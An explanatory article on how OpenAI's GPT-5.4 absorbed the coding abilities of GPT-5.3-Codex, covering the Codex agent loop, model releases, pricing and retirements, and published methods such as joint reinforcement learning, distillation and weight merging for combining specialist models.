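# How GPT-5.4 absorbed GPT-5.3-Codex, and why OpenAI agreed to buy Astral

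## What were Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex before the merger?

Codex is a software agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that writes and changes computer programs. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and Codex reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and tests, and returns the result. From May 2025, OpenAI developed a series of models specifically for Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable of them at the time, came out on 5 February 2026. On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that incorporated GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities, and began using it in Codex. On 19 March, the company announced that it would acquire Astral, which makes open-source tools for the programming language Python. Coding agents can run these tools as they work.

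### An old name for a new product

OpenAI first used the name Codex for a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. In 2021 the company trained GPT-3, its general model at the time, further on source code. Vaughan's *From Codex to GPT-5.4* reports that the training data was 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer sent the model a description and got code back. The model could not run the code or check whether it worked.

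OpenAI withdrew the 2021 model on 23 March 2023. In an email that a user pasted into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company cited the progress of its newer GPT-3.5 models at coding and told customers to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which handled both code and ordinary language. A general model had therefore already replaced a specialist coding model at OpenAI three years before GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quoted a person who had built on the old model and complained of less than a week's notice. OpenAI had never published the model itself, so nobody could keep a copy running.

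OpenAI reused the Codex name for the agent in 2025. On 16 April it launched Codex CLI, an open-source program that runs in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. On 16 May it added a version that runs in the cloud. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added notes about both launches to its 2021 announcement, along with a reminder that the old models were no longer available. OpenAI later released a desktop app and an extension for code editors.

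Some confusion remained because OpenAI also used "Codex" in the names of the models it trained for the agent. Gabriel Chua, who works with developers at OpenAI, defined Codex as model + harness + surfaces (quoted in Willison, 2026). The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The surfaces are where people use the agent, such as the app or the terminal. In this usage, "Codex" means the agent, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a model that OpenAI trained specially to work inside it.

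### How a coding agent works

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the harness inside Codex. He shows how the parts fit together by following a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

The model cannot open the README itself, because it only takes in and puts out text, in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the computer represents as numbers. The harness runs commands for it. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools that the model may call, the rules on which folders it may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request. The model's first reply is a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs that command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything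 to the model again. The model can then use the file's contents to produce the next command. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, such as a note that the diagram is in place. If the developer answers that something is missing from the diagram, a new turn begins with the whole history still in the prompt.

In agentic coding, the model uses the same loop on a longer job to edit several files, run the tests, read the failures and correct its mistakes.

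The prompt grows at every step, which has two consequences. The first is more computation. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the harness has sent about five million in total (1,000, then 2,000, then 3,000 and so on). OpenAI reduces the computation by caching, which lets its servers reuse their work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt and process only what is new. Bolin notes that switching models mid-conversation loses this saving, partly because each model has its own instructions near the top of the prompt. This affected anyone who moved between OpenAI's general and coding models within one task.

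The other consequence is that a task with hundreds of commands can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens, including its own output, that it can take into account at once. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version so that work can continue. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model wrote a plain summary. Later, the harness compacted the history automatically when it passed a set length. The shortened history now includes an encrypted item that people cannot read, which preserves more of the model's understanding of the conversation.

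Users can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. A README diagram, for example, needs little reasoning. The settings for GPT-5.3-Codex are low, medium, high and xhigh ("extra high"). OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends medium for everyday interactive work and high or xhigh for the hardest tasks.

Codex models differ from general ones in their training, and the main method OpenAI has named is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can often show whether code works. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes training codex-1, the agent's first model, this way on real coding tasks. The company wanted the model to write code that resembled human work, follow instructions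 exactly, and run tests repeatedly until they passed.

Chua also said that Codex models train "in the presence of the harness", which Willison had not seen anyone inside OpenAI acknowledge before. The models learn to call tools, recover from failures and carry on after compaction in the setting where they will later work, so part of their skill is specific to one set of tools. In its developer guide, OpenAI strongly recommends that developers who build their own harness copy the company's file-editing tool exactly, because the model trained on that tool's format, and warns that some other custom tools take more tuning.

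### From codex-1 to GPT-5.2-Codex

Until the end of 2025, OpenAI usually released a general model, trained a version of it further for coding, and put that version into Codex. The coding version usually became available days or weeks later through the API, which lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. The API dates below are from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

| Codex model | Release | General model of the time | In the API |
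|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | 16 May 2025 | o3 | Only a smaller relative, codex-mini-latest, 15 May 2025 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 4 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 14 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 24 February 2026 |

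codex-1 was a version of o3, a model that OpenAI had built for step-by-step reasoning. Its smaller relative was a version of o4-mini, meant for quick questions and edits in the terminal.

The effect of the extra training is easier to see in GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) compared it with GPT-5 on requests from the company's own staff. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens on the tenth of requests that called for the least output, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the tenth that called for the most. In trials it worked independently for more than seven hours at a time. These are OpenAI's own figures, and its employees aren't typical users, but the figures describe a real change in how the model handles tasks, not just a better score. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the model for general use and recommended GPT-5-Codex only for agentic coding in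 Codex or similar environments.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the pattern less neatly. It was built on an update to OpenAI's underlying reasoning model, which was trained on agentic tasks in software, mathematics and research. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model natively trained for compaction, which lets it work on a single task over millions of tokens. In internal tests it worked for more than 24 hours. It also introduced the xhigh setting. Three weeks later GPT-5.2, a general model, reached the API with xhigh and compaction among its new features. Coding models started from general ones, but features that first appeared in a coding model soon appeared in general models too.

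OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) returned to the usual approach of developing a general model, in this case GPT-5.2, further for coding. The new model was better at handling large code changes and Windows. But TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2-Codex for coding and security tasks* (2025) described it as combining GPT-5.2's professional knowledge with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's coding and terminal skills, so the idea of merging the general and Codex lines predated GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had also released five specialised coding models since May 2025, not counting small ones, although Vaughan treats GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's return to such models after a three-year break.

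### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before any general GPT-5.3 existed. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as one model that combines GPT-5.2-Codex's coding ability with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge, and that also runs 25% faster. OpenAI advertised it for slide decks, spreadsheets and user research as well as coding, and it matched GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's own test of office work.

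To demonstrate long coding tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex build a racing game and a diving game. After the initial request, the follow-ups were generic prompts chosen in advance, such as "improve the game", and the model kept revising over millions of tokens. In another demonstration, OpenAI asked both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex for an ordinary web page selling a subscription. GPT-5.3-Codex showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price, while GPT-5.2-Codex showed the yearly total. These selected examples are weak evidence of average results, but they show that OpenAI wanted a model that fills in what a vague request leaves out. Users could also question and redirect the model while it worked.

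The merger therefore took two steps. In February OpenAI broadened its specialized coding model, producing GPT-5.3-Codex, which could do much of a general model's work. In March it built that model's coding abilities into a general model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex was still designed mainly for coding, and OpenAI's guide describes it as a model for agentic coding in Codex or similar environments. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated as having High capability in cybersecurity.

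A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a smaller and much faster variant, able to produce more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialized chips from Cerebras. It accepted only text, had a context window of 128,000 tokens and did not run tests unless the user asked. OpenAI offered it as a preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

#### Did the model help to create itself?

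OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" drew the most attention. According to the company, researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, to follow patterns in it, and to build applications that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and to find out why caching was failing. When a researcher wanted to know during early testing how much the model got done per turn, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to detect progress, clarifying questions and the mood of users' replies, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

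Some headlines turned this into "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, because other software companies also use such tools to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. The objection is right about the headlines, since OpenAI's list doesn't include the model designing its own training method or running the project without people. Several items credit "Codex", the agent, without specifying which model it used, and others, such as adjusting computing capacity during the launch, came after the model existed. The closest item to self-creation is the work on the training run, where Codex also proposed fixes.

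OpenAI's claim that the tool made its own developers faster is still significant. The company described a "powerful acceleration" but gave no figure, so outsiders could not judge its size. But OpenAI's formal assessment of the model's safety, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the High grade for AI self-improvement.

#### Who could use it, and when?

At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was available to people with paid ChatGPT plans wherever they could use Codex, which meant the app, the terminal, the editor extension and the web. OpenAI said only that it was working to enable API access safely "soon". The model was "Codex-only" for these first days, but not for the whole month before GPT-5.4. According to Vaughan's timeline, it became generally available on 9 February in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant outside OpenAI's own products. On 24 February, 19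 days after the launch, OpenAI released it in the Responses API, the newer of its interfaces for building agents, which let developers run the model in their own harnesses. GPT-5.4 arrived nine days later, on 5 March.

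## What did GPT-5.4 change for people who use Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, the API and Codex on the same day, 5 March 2026. Its Codex models had usually reached the API days or weeks after they reached Codex. In ChatGPT, the new model was called GPT-5.4 Thinking. It replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking for Plus, Team and Pro subscribers, who could still select the older model until 5 June. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts could turn on GPT-5.4 Thinking early. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version for the hardest tasks, in ChatGPT and the API but not in Codex.

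OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* described the model as the company's first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI chose the number 5.4 to mark that jump and to simplify the choice of model in Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*, there had been no GPT-5.3 Thinking. OpenAI had used the number 5.3 for the Codex model and for GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast chat model released two days before GPT-5.4. A general reasoning model called GPT-5.3 would have left Codex users unsure whether it or GPT-5.3-Codex was better at coding.

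It was unclear from the name GPT-5.4 what would happen to the specialist models. On the day of the release, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wondered in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* whether a GPT-5.4 Codex would follow or whether OpenAI had merged that line into its main one. The menu in Codex also got longer at first and shrank only later, because for the next month it listed GPT-5.4 alongside models going back to GPT-5.

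### One model for more kinds of work

Before March, a developer who wanted both careful coding and good general assistance had a reason to switch between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. Switching mid-task threw away the cached work on the prompt. With GPT-5.4, the developer could plan a feature, write it, test it in a browser and prepare a slide deck about it in one conversation.

Trying out the feature depends on computer use, in which a model operates software as a person would. GPT-5.4 can write code that controls a browser through a library such as Playwright, or it can look at screenshots and reply with mouse clicks and keystrokes, which the harness carries out. Developers can set when the model must ask for confirmation before acting. OpenAI also raised the maximum resolution of the model's input images to 10.24 million pixels, and early testers found that it clicked more accurately as a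 result.

OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its first general-purpose model with native computer use. The qualifier "general-purpose" matters because GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost as well on the company's main test of desktop use once it also received full-resolution screenshots. The ability was therefore less new to people who already used GPT-5.3-Codex than to those coming from GPT-5.2.

To show coding and computer use together, OpenAI released an experimental Codex add-on, Playwright (Interactive), that lets the agent test a web or desktop app while building it. In the demonstration, GPT-5.4 generated the artwork and wrote the code for a theme-park game. It then opened the game in a browser and played several rounds, laying and removing paths, adding rides, and checking that the guests, queues and on-screen figures responded correctly. The prompt ran to two paragraphs and spelled out both the features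 and the checks, although OpenAI described it as lightly specified. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the agent can carry out a test plan than that it can come up with one.

OpenAI also introduced tool search in the API, which shortens prompts for agents with many tools. An agent may have access to dozens of outside services, such as a calendar, a database or a bug tracker, often through MCP servers (programs that offer their functions to a model in a standard format). Each function needs a definition of what it does and what information it requires. Previously the harness put every definition into the prompt at the start, which could add tens of thousands of tokens to each request. With tool search, GPT-5.4 starts with a short list of the tools and looks up a tool's full definition when it needs it. The definition goes at the end of the conversation, so the beginning of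 the prompt stays the same and the cache still works.

OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, with 36 MCP servers connected. Total token use fell by 47% with no loss of accuracy. Few developers connect 36 servers to a coding project, and those with a handful of tools should expect a much smaller saving. The bill may also fall by less than the token count, because tool definitions cached at the top of a prompt are already cheap to reuse. The saving in context space is more certain, since loading fewer definitions leaves more room for code.

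GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.3-Codex most in office work. OpenAI focused on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and updated the spreadsheet and presentation skills (packaged instructions for a type of task) that Codex can use. On OpenAI's internal test of spreadsheet models that a junior investment banker might build, GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3%, against 79.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 68.4% for GPT-5.2. The Decoder called the coding gains modest by comparison.

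GPT-5.4 had no fresher knowledge of programming libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex, because both have a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. Cloud tasks, which run on OpenAI's computers instead of the developer's, were an exception to the move to a single model. OpenAI's *Codex Models*, a list from later in the spring, shows GPT-5.4 as available in the app, the terminal and the editor extension but not in the cloud, where GPT-5.3-Codex was still available. Users could not change the default model for cloud tasks. An older OpenAI price table includes a rate for cloud tasks on GPT-5.4, so the arrangement may have varied over time.

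### A longer context and a faster mode

GPT-5.4 can take in far more text than GPT-5.3-Codex, but Codex did not use the extra capacity by default. The standard context window in Codex was 272,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex had a 400,000-token window, which also left 272,000 tokens for input after subtracting the 128,000 it could use for output, so users who kept the default settings had about as much room for input as before.

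Users could try an experimental context window of one million tokens by raising two values in Codex's configuration file: `model_context_window`, which sets the size of the window, and `model_auto_compact_token_limit`, which sets the length at which the harness compacts the history. This let a task run longer before compaction, but any request above 272,000 tokens counted double against the user's limits.

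Developers who paid through the API faced a similar jump in price. According to *GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's developer documentation page for the model, a prompt with more than 272,000 input tokens doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the full session. A prompt of 272,000 new tokens therefore costs $0.68, while one of 273,000 costs about $1.37.

GPT-5.4 also performed worse when it used the larger context window. OpenAI tested it on Graphwalks, a test of tracing connections through a network written out as text. It scored 93.0% when the text was up to 128,000 tokens long and 21.4% when it was between 256,000 and one million. The task is similar to following a function through the files that call it, though it doesn't test programming directly. The Decoder likewise warned that too much or imprecise context tends to make the model less reliable. A developer with a large project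 would usually do better to give the agent the relevant files than to pay double to include everything.

Codex users could also pay for speed. Typing `/fast on` in the terminal made the same GPT-5.4 model generate tokens up to 1.5 times as fast. According to *Speed*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, fast mode used credits, the units in which OpenAI charges for Codex, at twice the normal rate. It could cut 30 minutes of text generation to 20, but it didn't shorten the time the developer's own computer took to run tests. Fast mode worked only for people who signed in with a ChatGPT account. Those who used an API key, which bills each request to a developer account, could buy the same speed through OpenAI's priority service at twice the standard price.

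WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, later timed fast mode when it cost 2.5 times the normal credits, a higher rate than GPT-5.4's. It measured a speedup of 1.42 times, or 1.53 without one run that hit repeated errors, which agrees with OpenAI's figure. But in the same test, with four runs of each setup, fast mode in Codex was only about as fast as the ordinary API, so subscribers were paying extra for a speed that API customers already had.

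OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that it recommended for quick coding tasks and for subagents, which take on part of a job while the main agent continues. It costs $0.75 per million input tokens in the API, less than a third of the price of GPT-5.4. A developer might have GPT-5.4 plan a change and have a GPT-5.4 mini subagent search the project for every place the change affects.

### How long the older models stayed

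OpenAI hid six models from the Codex menu on 7 April and removed them a week later for people who signed in with ChatGPT, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI retiring older models in Codex from 14th April*. The six were GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and four Codex models, including GPT-5.2-Codex. Removing them simplified the choice of model more than the name GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.3-Codex in that round and still listed it as a recommended model after releasing GPT-5.5, with a note that its coding capabilities "now also power GPT-5.4". By 2 June, ChatGPT subscribers could no longer use it in Codex. They had therefore been able to choose between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 for less than three months. That day, in a thread about the removal on OpenAI's developer forum, KenkoGeek (2026) called GPT-5.3-Codex the "best and most balanced model" and asked for its return. Another user complained of little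 or no warning.

GPT-5.3-Codex stayed available longer in the API. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut the model down there on 1 April 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Sol, a later general model, as the replacement. Six months is twice the minimum notice it promises for specialised models. Until the shutdown, developers could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex at API prices. One person in the forum thread got it back in Codex by signing in with an API key. Another tried this and failed, and spent about $10 in two hours on GPT-5.5 instead.

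On 31 July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini would leave Codex on 31 August for people signed in with ChatGPT, though both would stay in the API. Subscribers therefore had GPT-5.4 in Codex for just under six months. In late 2026 OpenAI's published credit rates for business customers still included GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company still used that model for Codex's code review, which checks proposed changes for mistakes.

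It is harder to tell when Codex-Spark, the small and very fast variant, was deprecated. It was still available to Pro subscribers in the GPT-5.5 period. A third-party catalogue, LLM Reference's *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, now marks it as deprecated in favour of GPT-6.1 Sol but gives no date. OpenAI's schedule of API shutdowns doesn't settle the question, because Spark was never a standard API model.

### What the same task cost

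GPT-5.4 costs more per token than the models it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists that model's API prices as $1.75 per million input tokens, $0.175 per million cached input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4 costs $2.50, $0.25 and $15, which is 43% more for input and cached input and 7% more for output.

The effect on a bill depends on the mix of new input, cached input and output tokens. For example, fixing a bug with Codex might use, in total, 50,000 tokens of new input (the request, the files and the test results), 150,000 tokens of cached input, and 10,000 tokens of output, including the model's reasoning.

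| Part of the task | Tokens | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 50,000 | $0.0875 | $0.1250 |
| Cached input | 150,000 | $0.0263 | $0.0375 |
| Output | 10,000 | $0.1400 | $0.1500 |
| Total | 210,000 | $0.2538 | $0.3125 |

With the same number of tokens, the task costs 23% more on GPT-5.4. To break even, GPT-5.4 would have to use about 19% fewer tokens in every row (0.2538 ÷ 0.3125 ≈ 0.81). The saving needed would be only 7% for a task that was all output and 30% for one that was all input. Long agentic tasks are closer to all input, because the harness resends the growing history at every step.

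The saving may also come more from output than from input, because a model that reasons more briefly may still have to read the same files. If the input in this example stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would have to cut its output by 39%, from 10,000 tokens to about 6,100, to match the old price.

OpenAI argued that efficiency would help offset the higher prices. It called GPT-5.4 its most token-efficient reasoning model yet, using "significantly fewer tokens" than GPT-5.2, but did not give an overall figure. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Clash in AI Efficiency Race*, a brief news item, GPT-5.3-Codex was already much more efficient than GPT-5.2-Codex, using 44,000 tokens on a standard coding test where the older model used 92,000, both at the xhigh setting. If that report is right, GPT-5.4 could use far fewer tokens than GPT-5.2 without using fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

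OpenAI's estimates for subscribers suggest that GPT-5.4 cost more per task than GPT-5.3-Codex. *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026) reproduces an older price table, which OpenAI had kept for some Enterprise customers, with the average credits that each model used. A message in a local task took about 7 credits with GPT-5.4 and 5 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and a cloud task took about 34 and 25, respectively. OpenAI's later rates for GPT-5.3-Codex imply 25 credits to the dollar, which would put the local messages at about 28 and 20 cents. These increases of 36% to 40% are close to the rise in the input price, so GPT-5.4 probably saved few tokens, if any. However, the figures are rounded averages, and people may have given the two models different work.

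Users noticed the difference in their usage limits, which matter more to subscribers than token prices. In the forum thread about the retirement, one person reported using up a five-hour allowance with one or two tasks on GPT-5.4 at medium effort, after rarely reaching the limit with GPT-5.3-Codex. Another said that replacing a logo in 16 files, a change of 36 lines, had used 11% of the allowance. People who join a thread to protest are not a representative sample, and neither person gave token counts, but their reports are consistent with OpenAI's averages. A developer moving from GPT-5.2 may well have broken even on GPT-5.4, but one moving from GPT-5.3-Codex probably paid more for each coding task, and got the most for the money if the work also included spreadsheets, presentations or a large set of tools.

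## How can a specialist's skills be put into a general model?

OpenAI has said little about how it put GPT-5.3-Codex's skills into GPT-5.4. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 "incorporates the industry-leading coding capabilities" of GPT-5.3-Codex, but did not name a method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training only in general terms that also apply to the company's other reasoning models. The data came from the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers. Through reinforcement learning, the models learn to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

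According to the system card, OpenAI trained its agents to undo their own changes after a long task while leaving simulated user work alone. It also trained GPT-5.4 to follow the confirmation rules that OpenAI and the developer supply for computer use, instead of building in one fixed rule. At least some of GPT-5.4's behaviour as an agent therefore came from new training, not from GPT-5.3-Codex.

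Neither document identifies the model OpenAI started from when training GPT-5.4, or explains whether OpenAI reused GPT-5.3-Codex's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output), its answers, or only its training tasks. "Merging" here means that one model does the work of two. The word does not show that OpenAI combined two sets of weights, although researchers often use it in that sense. The two models have the same knowledge cutoff, which is consistent with a common starting point but does not prove one.

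Other laboratories have published much more than OpenAI about their methods. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods by what they reuse. A developer can pool the specialists' training tasks in one joint run, combine the specialists' weights, or have the specialists teach another model. Experiments show what each method can achieve, but they don't establish which one OpenAI chose.

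### One training run for all the skills

Joint reinforcement learning trains a single model on coding and all other domains in the same run. The developer collects tasks from each domain, chooses how to grade them, and decides how often to draw from each domain. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score is its grade minus the average grade for that task.

Suppose the model tries four times to fix a bug, and only one attempt passes the tests. The grades are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The successful attempt gets a score of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The next task may be a spreadsheet or a science question with a different grader, but all the updates change the same weights.

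For part of its training, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a joint run that combined reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The aim was to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns skills one after another loses the earlier ones.

Joint training also takes relatively little computing time. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested it on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, covering mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. One joint run took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train five specialists and distil them into one model, and the average scores were nearly the same. However, the coding specialist scored slightly higher than the jointly trained model on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, with 65.0% and 58.9% against 63.2% and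 56.6%.

The method becomes harder to manage as the number of skills grows. NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that each domain then supplies only a few examples to each update, which limits how much the model can learn about it. NVIDIA began with a joint run, then trained more than ten specialists to improve individual skills further.

If OpenAI used this route, it could have added its coding tasks and graders to the general model's training without using GPT-5.3-Codex itself. Because Codex models are trained with the harness, some of those tasks would probably have had to run inside it for GPT-5.4 to learn the same habits.

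### Specialists as teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. If there are several specialists, each can be the teacher for its own subject.

In the simplest version, the specialists write training examples for the general model. DeepSeek trained specialists in six domains, including programming and agentic coding, and had them generate data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the resulting models performed only marginally below the specialists, and that later reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. The weakness is that the general model learns from answers it did not write, so if it makes an early mistake in its own work, it may reach a situation that no specialist's example covers.

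On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. The developer sends each task to the student and passes the student's answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher does not write an answer of its own. At each position it computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token, given everything the student had written up to there. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which researchers measure with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

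divergence = sum over all possible next tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. With several teachers, the developer adds up the divergences and can give some domains more weight.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the average of a list. The student calculates both `total` and `average` correctly but mistakenly ends with `return total`. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each word as one token and allow one alternative at each position, `print` for `return` and `average` for `total`.

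| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Coding teacher's probability | Token's score, ln(teacher ÷ student) | Divergence at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.22 |
| `total` | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | 0.53 |

The second divergence is 0.60 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.15) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.53. The positive score makes `return` more likely in this position, and the negative score makes `total` less likely. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.70 for `return` and 0.30 for `total`, the combined divergence falls from 0.75 to 0.10. A failed test would have penalized both tokens, although only the second was wrong. Feedback on each token is the main advantage of on-policy distillation, especially for an agent whose answer may run to thousands of tokens.

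Laboratories differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that this saves resources but gives noisy estimates and often makes training unstable. It instead compared the teachers' and student's probabilities over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, using more than ten teachers. In DeepSeek-V4, on-policy distillation completely replaced the joint reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2.

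Distillation and reinforcement learning can also overlap. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that treats the teacher's score for each token as a reward and by default adds other rewards, such as one for a correct result. OpenAI's statement that its models learn through reinforcement learning therefore does not rule out distillation.

### How much of the teacher's skill the student kept

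Xiaomi and NVIDIA both published scores for the teacher and for the student before and after distillation. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks in a terminal. The last column shows how much of the teacher's initial lead the student made up.

| Model and test | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share of lead gained |
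|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |

Both students scored 0.8 points lower than their teachers on SWE-Bench Verified, which of these tests is the most like everyday work in Codex. NVIDIA's student beat its teacher on Terminal-Bench. Data science was one area where it did much better, and NVIDIA suggests that training on office work may have helped there. The companies that built the models reported these figures, and a difference of less than a point may be noise.

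Other skills transferred less well. NVIDIA's student closed only 17% of the gap with its teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Xiaomi's closed about a third of the gap on BrowseComp, which tests persistent web research. NVIDIA attributes the exam result to a large set of worked solutions that the teacher was trained on and the student was not. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can only grade what the student writes, so if the student almost never produces the right line of reasoning, the teacher has little chance to reinforce it.

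NVIDIA's partial remedy was to train the student briefly, before distillation, on examples from the teacher's own training data, so that the two would approach tasks in a similar way. The student then scored 46.7 on GDPval, a test of professional office work, compared with 35.3 without this warm-up and 49.5 for the teacher. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. A general model that can already work in a code repository should therefore be easier to teach than one that has to learn agentic coding from scratch.

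A student that only imitates may also stop improving once it matches its teachers. In experiments with 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, Wu and colleagues found that distillation quickly reached the specialists' level but did not exceed it on average. Terminal-Bench shows that this limit is not absolute. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), researchers used the teachers to choose the direction of learning and kept rewards for correct answers. Their student beat its specialist on all four tasks, by 14 points on average. The specialists were small models, so the margin may not hold for large ones.

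### Combining the weights directly

Weight merging, in its basic form, needs no further training. The developer takes specialists that started as copies of the same model and subtracts the starting weights from each one's weights. This leaves the changes that made each one a specialist. The developer then scales those changes and adds them all to the starting model's weights.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Training one copy of the model on code raises it to 0.58, and training another on writing lowers it to 0.44. Averaging the two specialists gives 0.51, which cancels most of both changes. More elaborate methods are designed to avoid this. TIES, for example, drops small changes, and where the remaining changes to a weight go in opposite directions, it keeps only those in one direction. Here it could keep the increase from coding and discard the decrease from writing, which might make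 the merged model worse at writing.

The choice of formula can matter a lot. In *To Mix or To Merge*, simple averaging scored 53.7 across nine tests, compared with 61.0 for TIES and 61.6 for on-policy distillation. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no statistically detectable difference between merged specialists and a jointly trained model on AppWorld, a test of agents in simulated apps, but the test was too noisy to separate models that differed by one or two tasks.

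Developers have also used weight merging in commercial models. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), Command A's developers combined separately trained specialists by averaging their weights. Models made this way may behave inconsistently and need more training.

Merging works best when the specialists have not moved far from their starting point. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested six specialists trained extensively on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Simple averaging recovered 24% of the specialists' average gain, ordinary on-policy distillation recovered 30%, and TIES recovered 42%.

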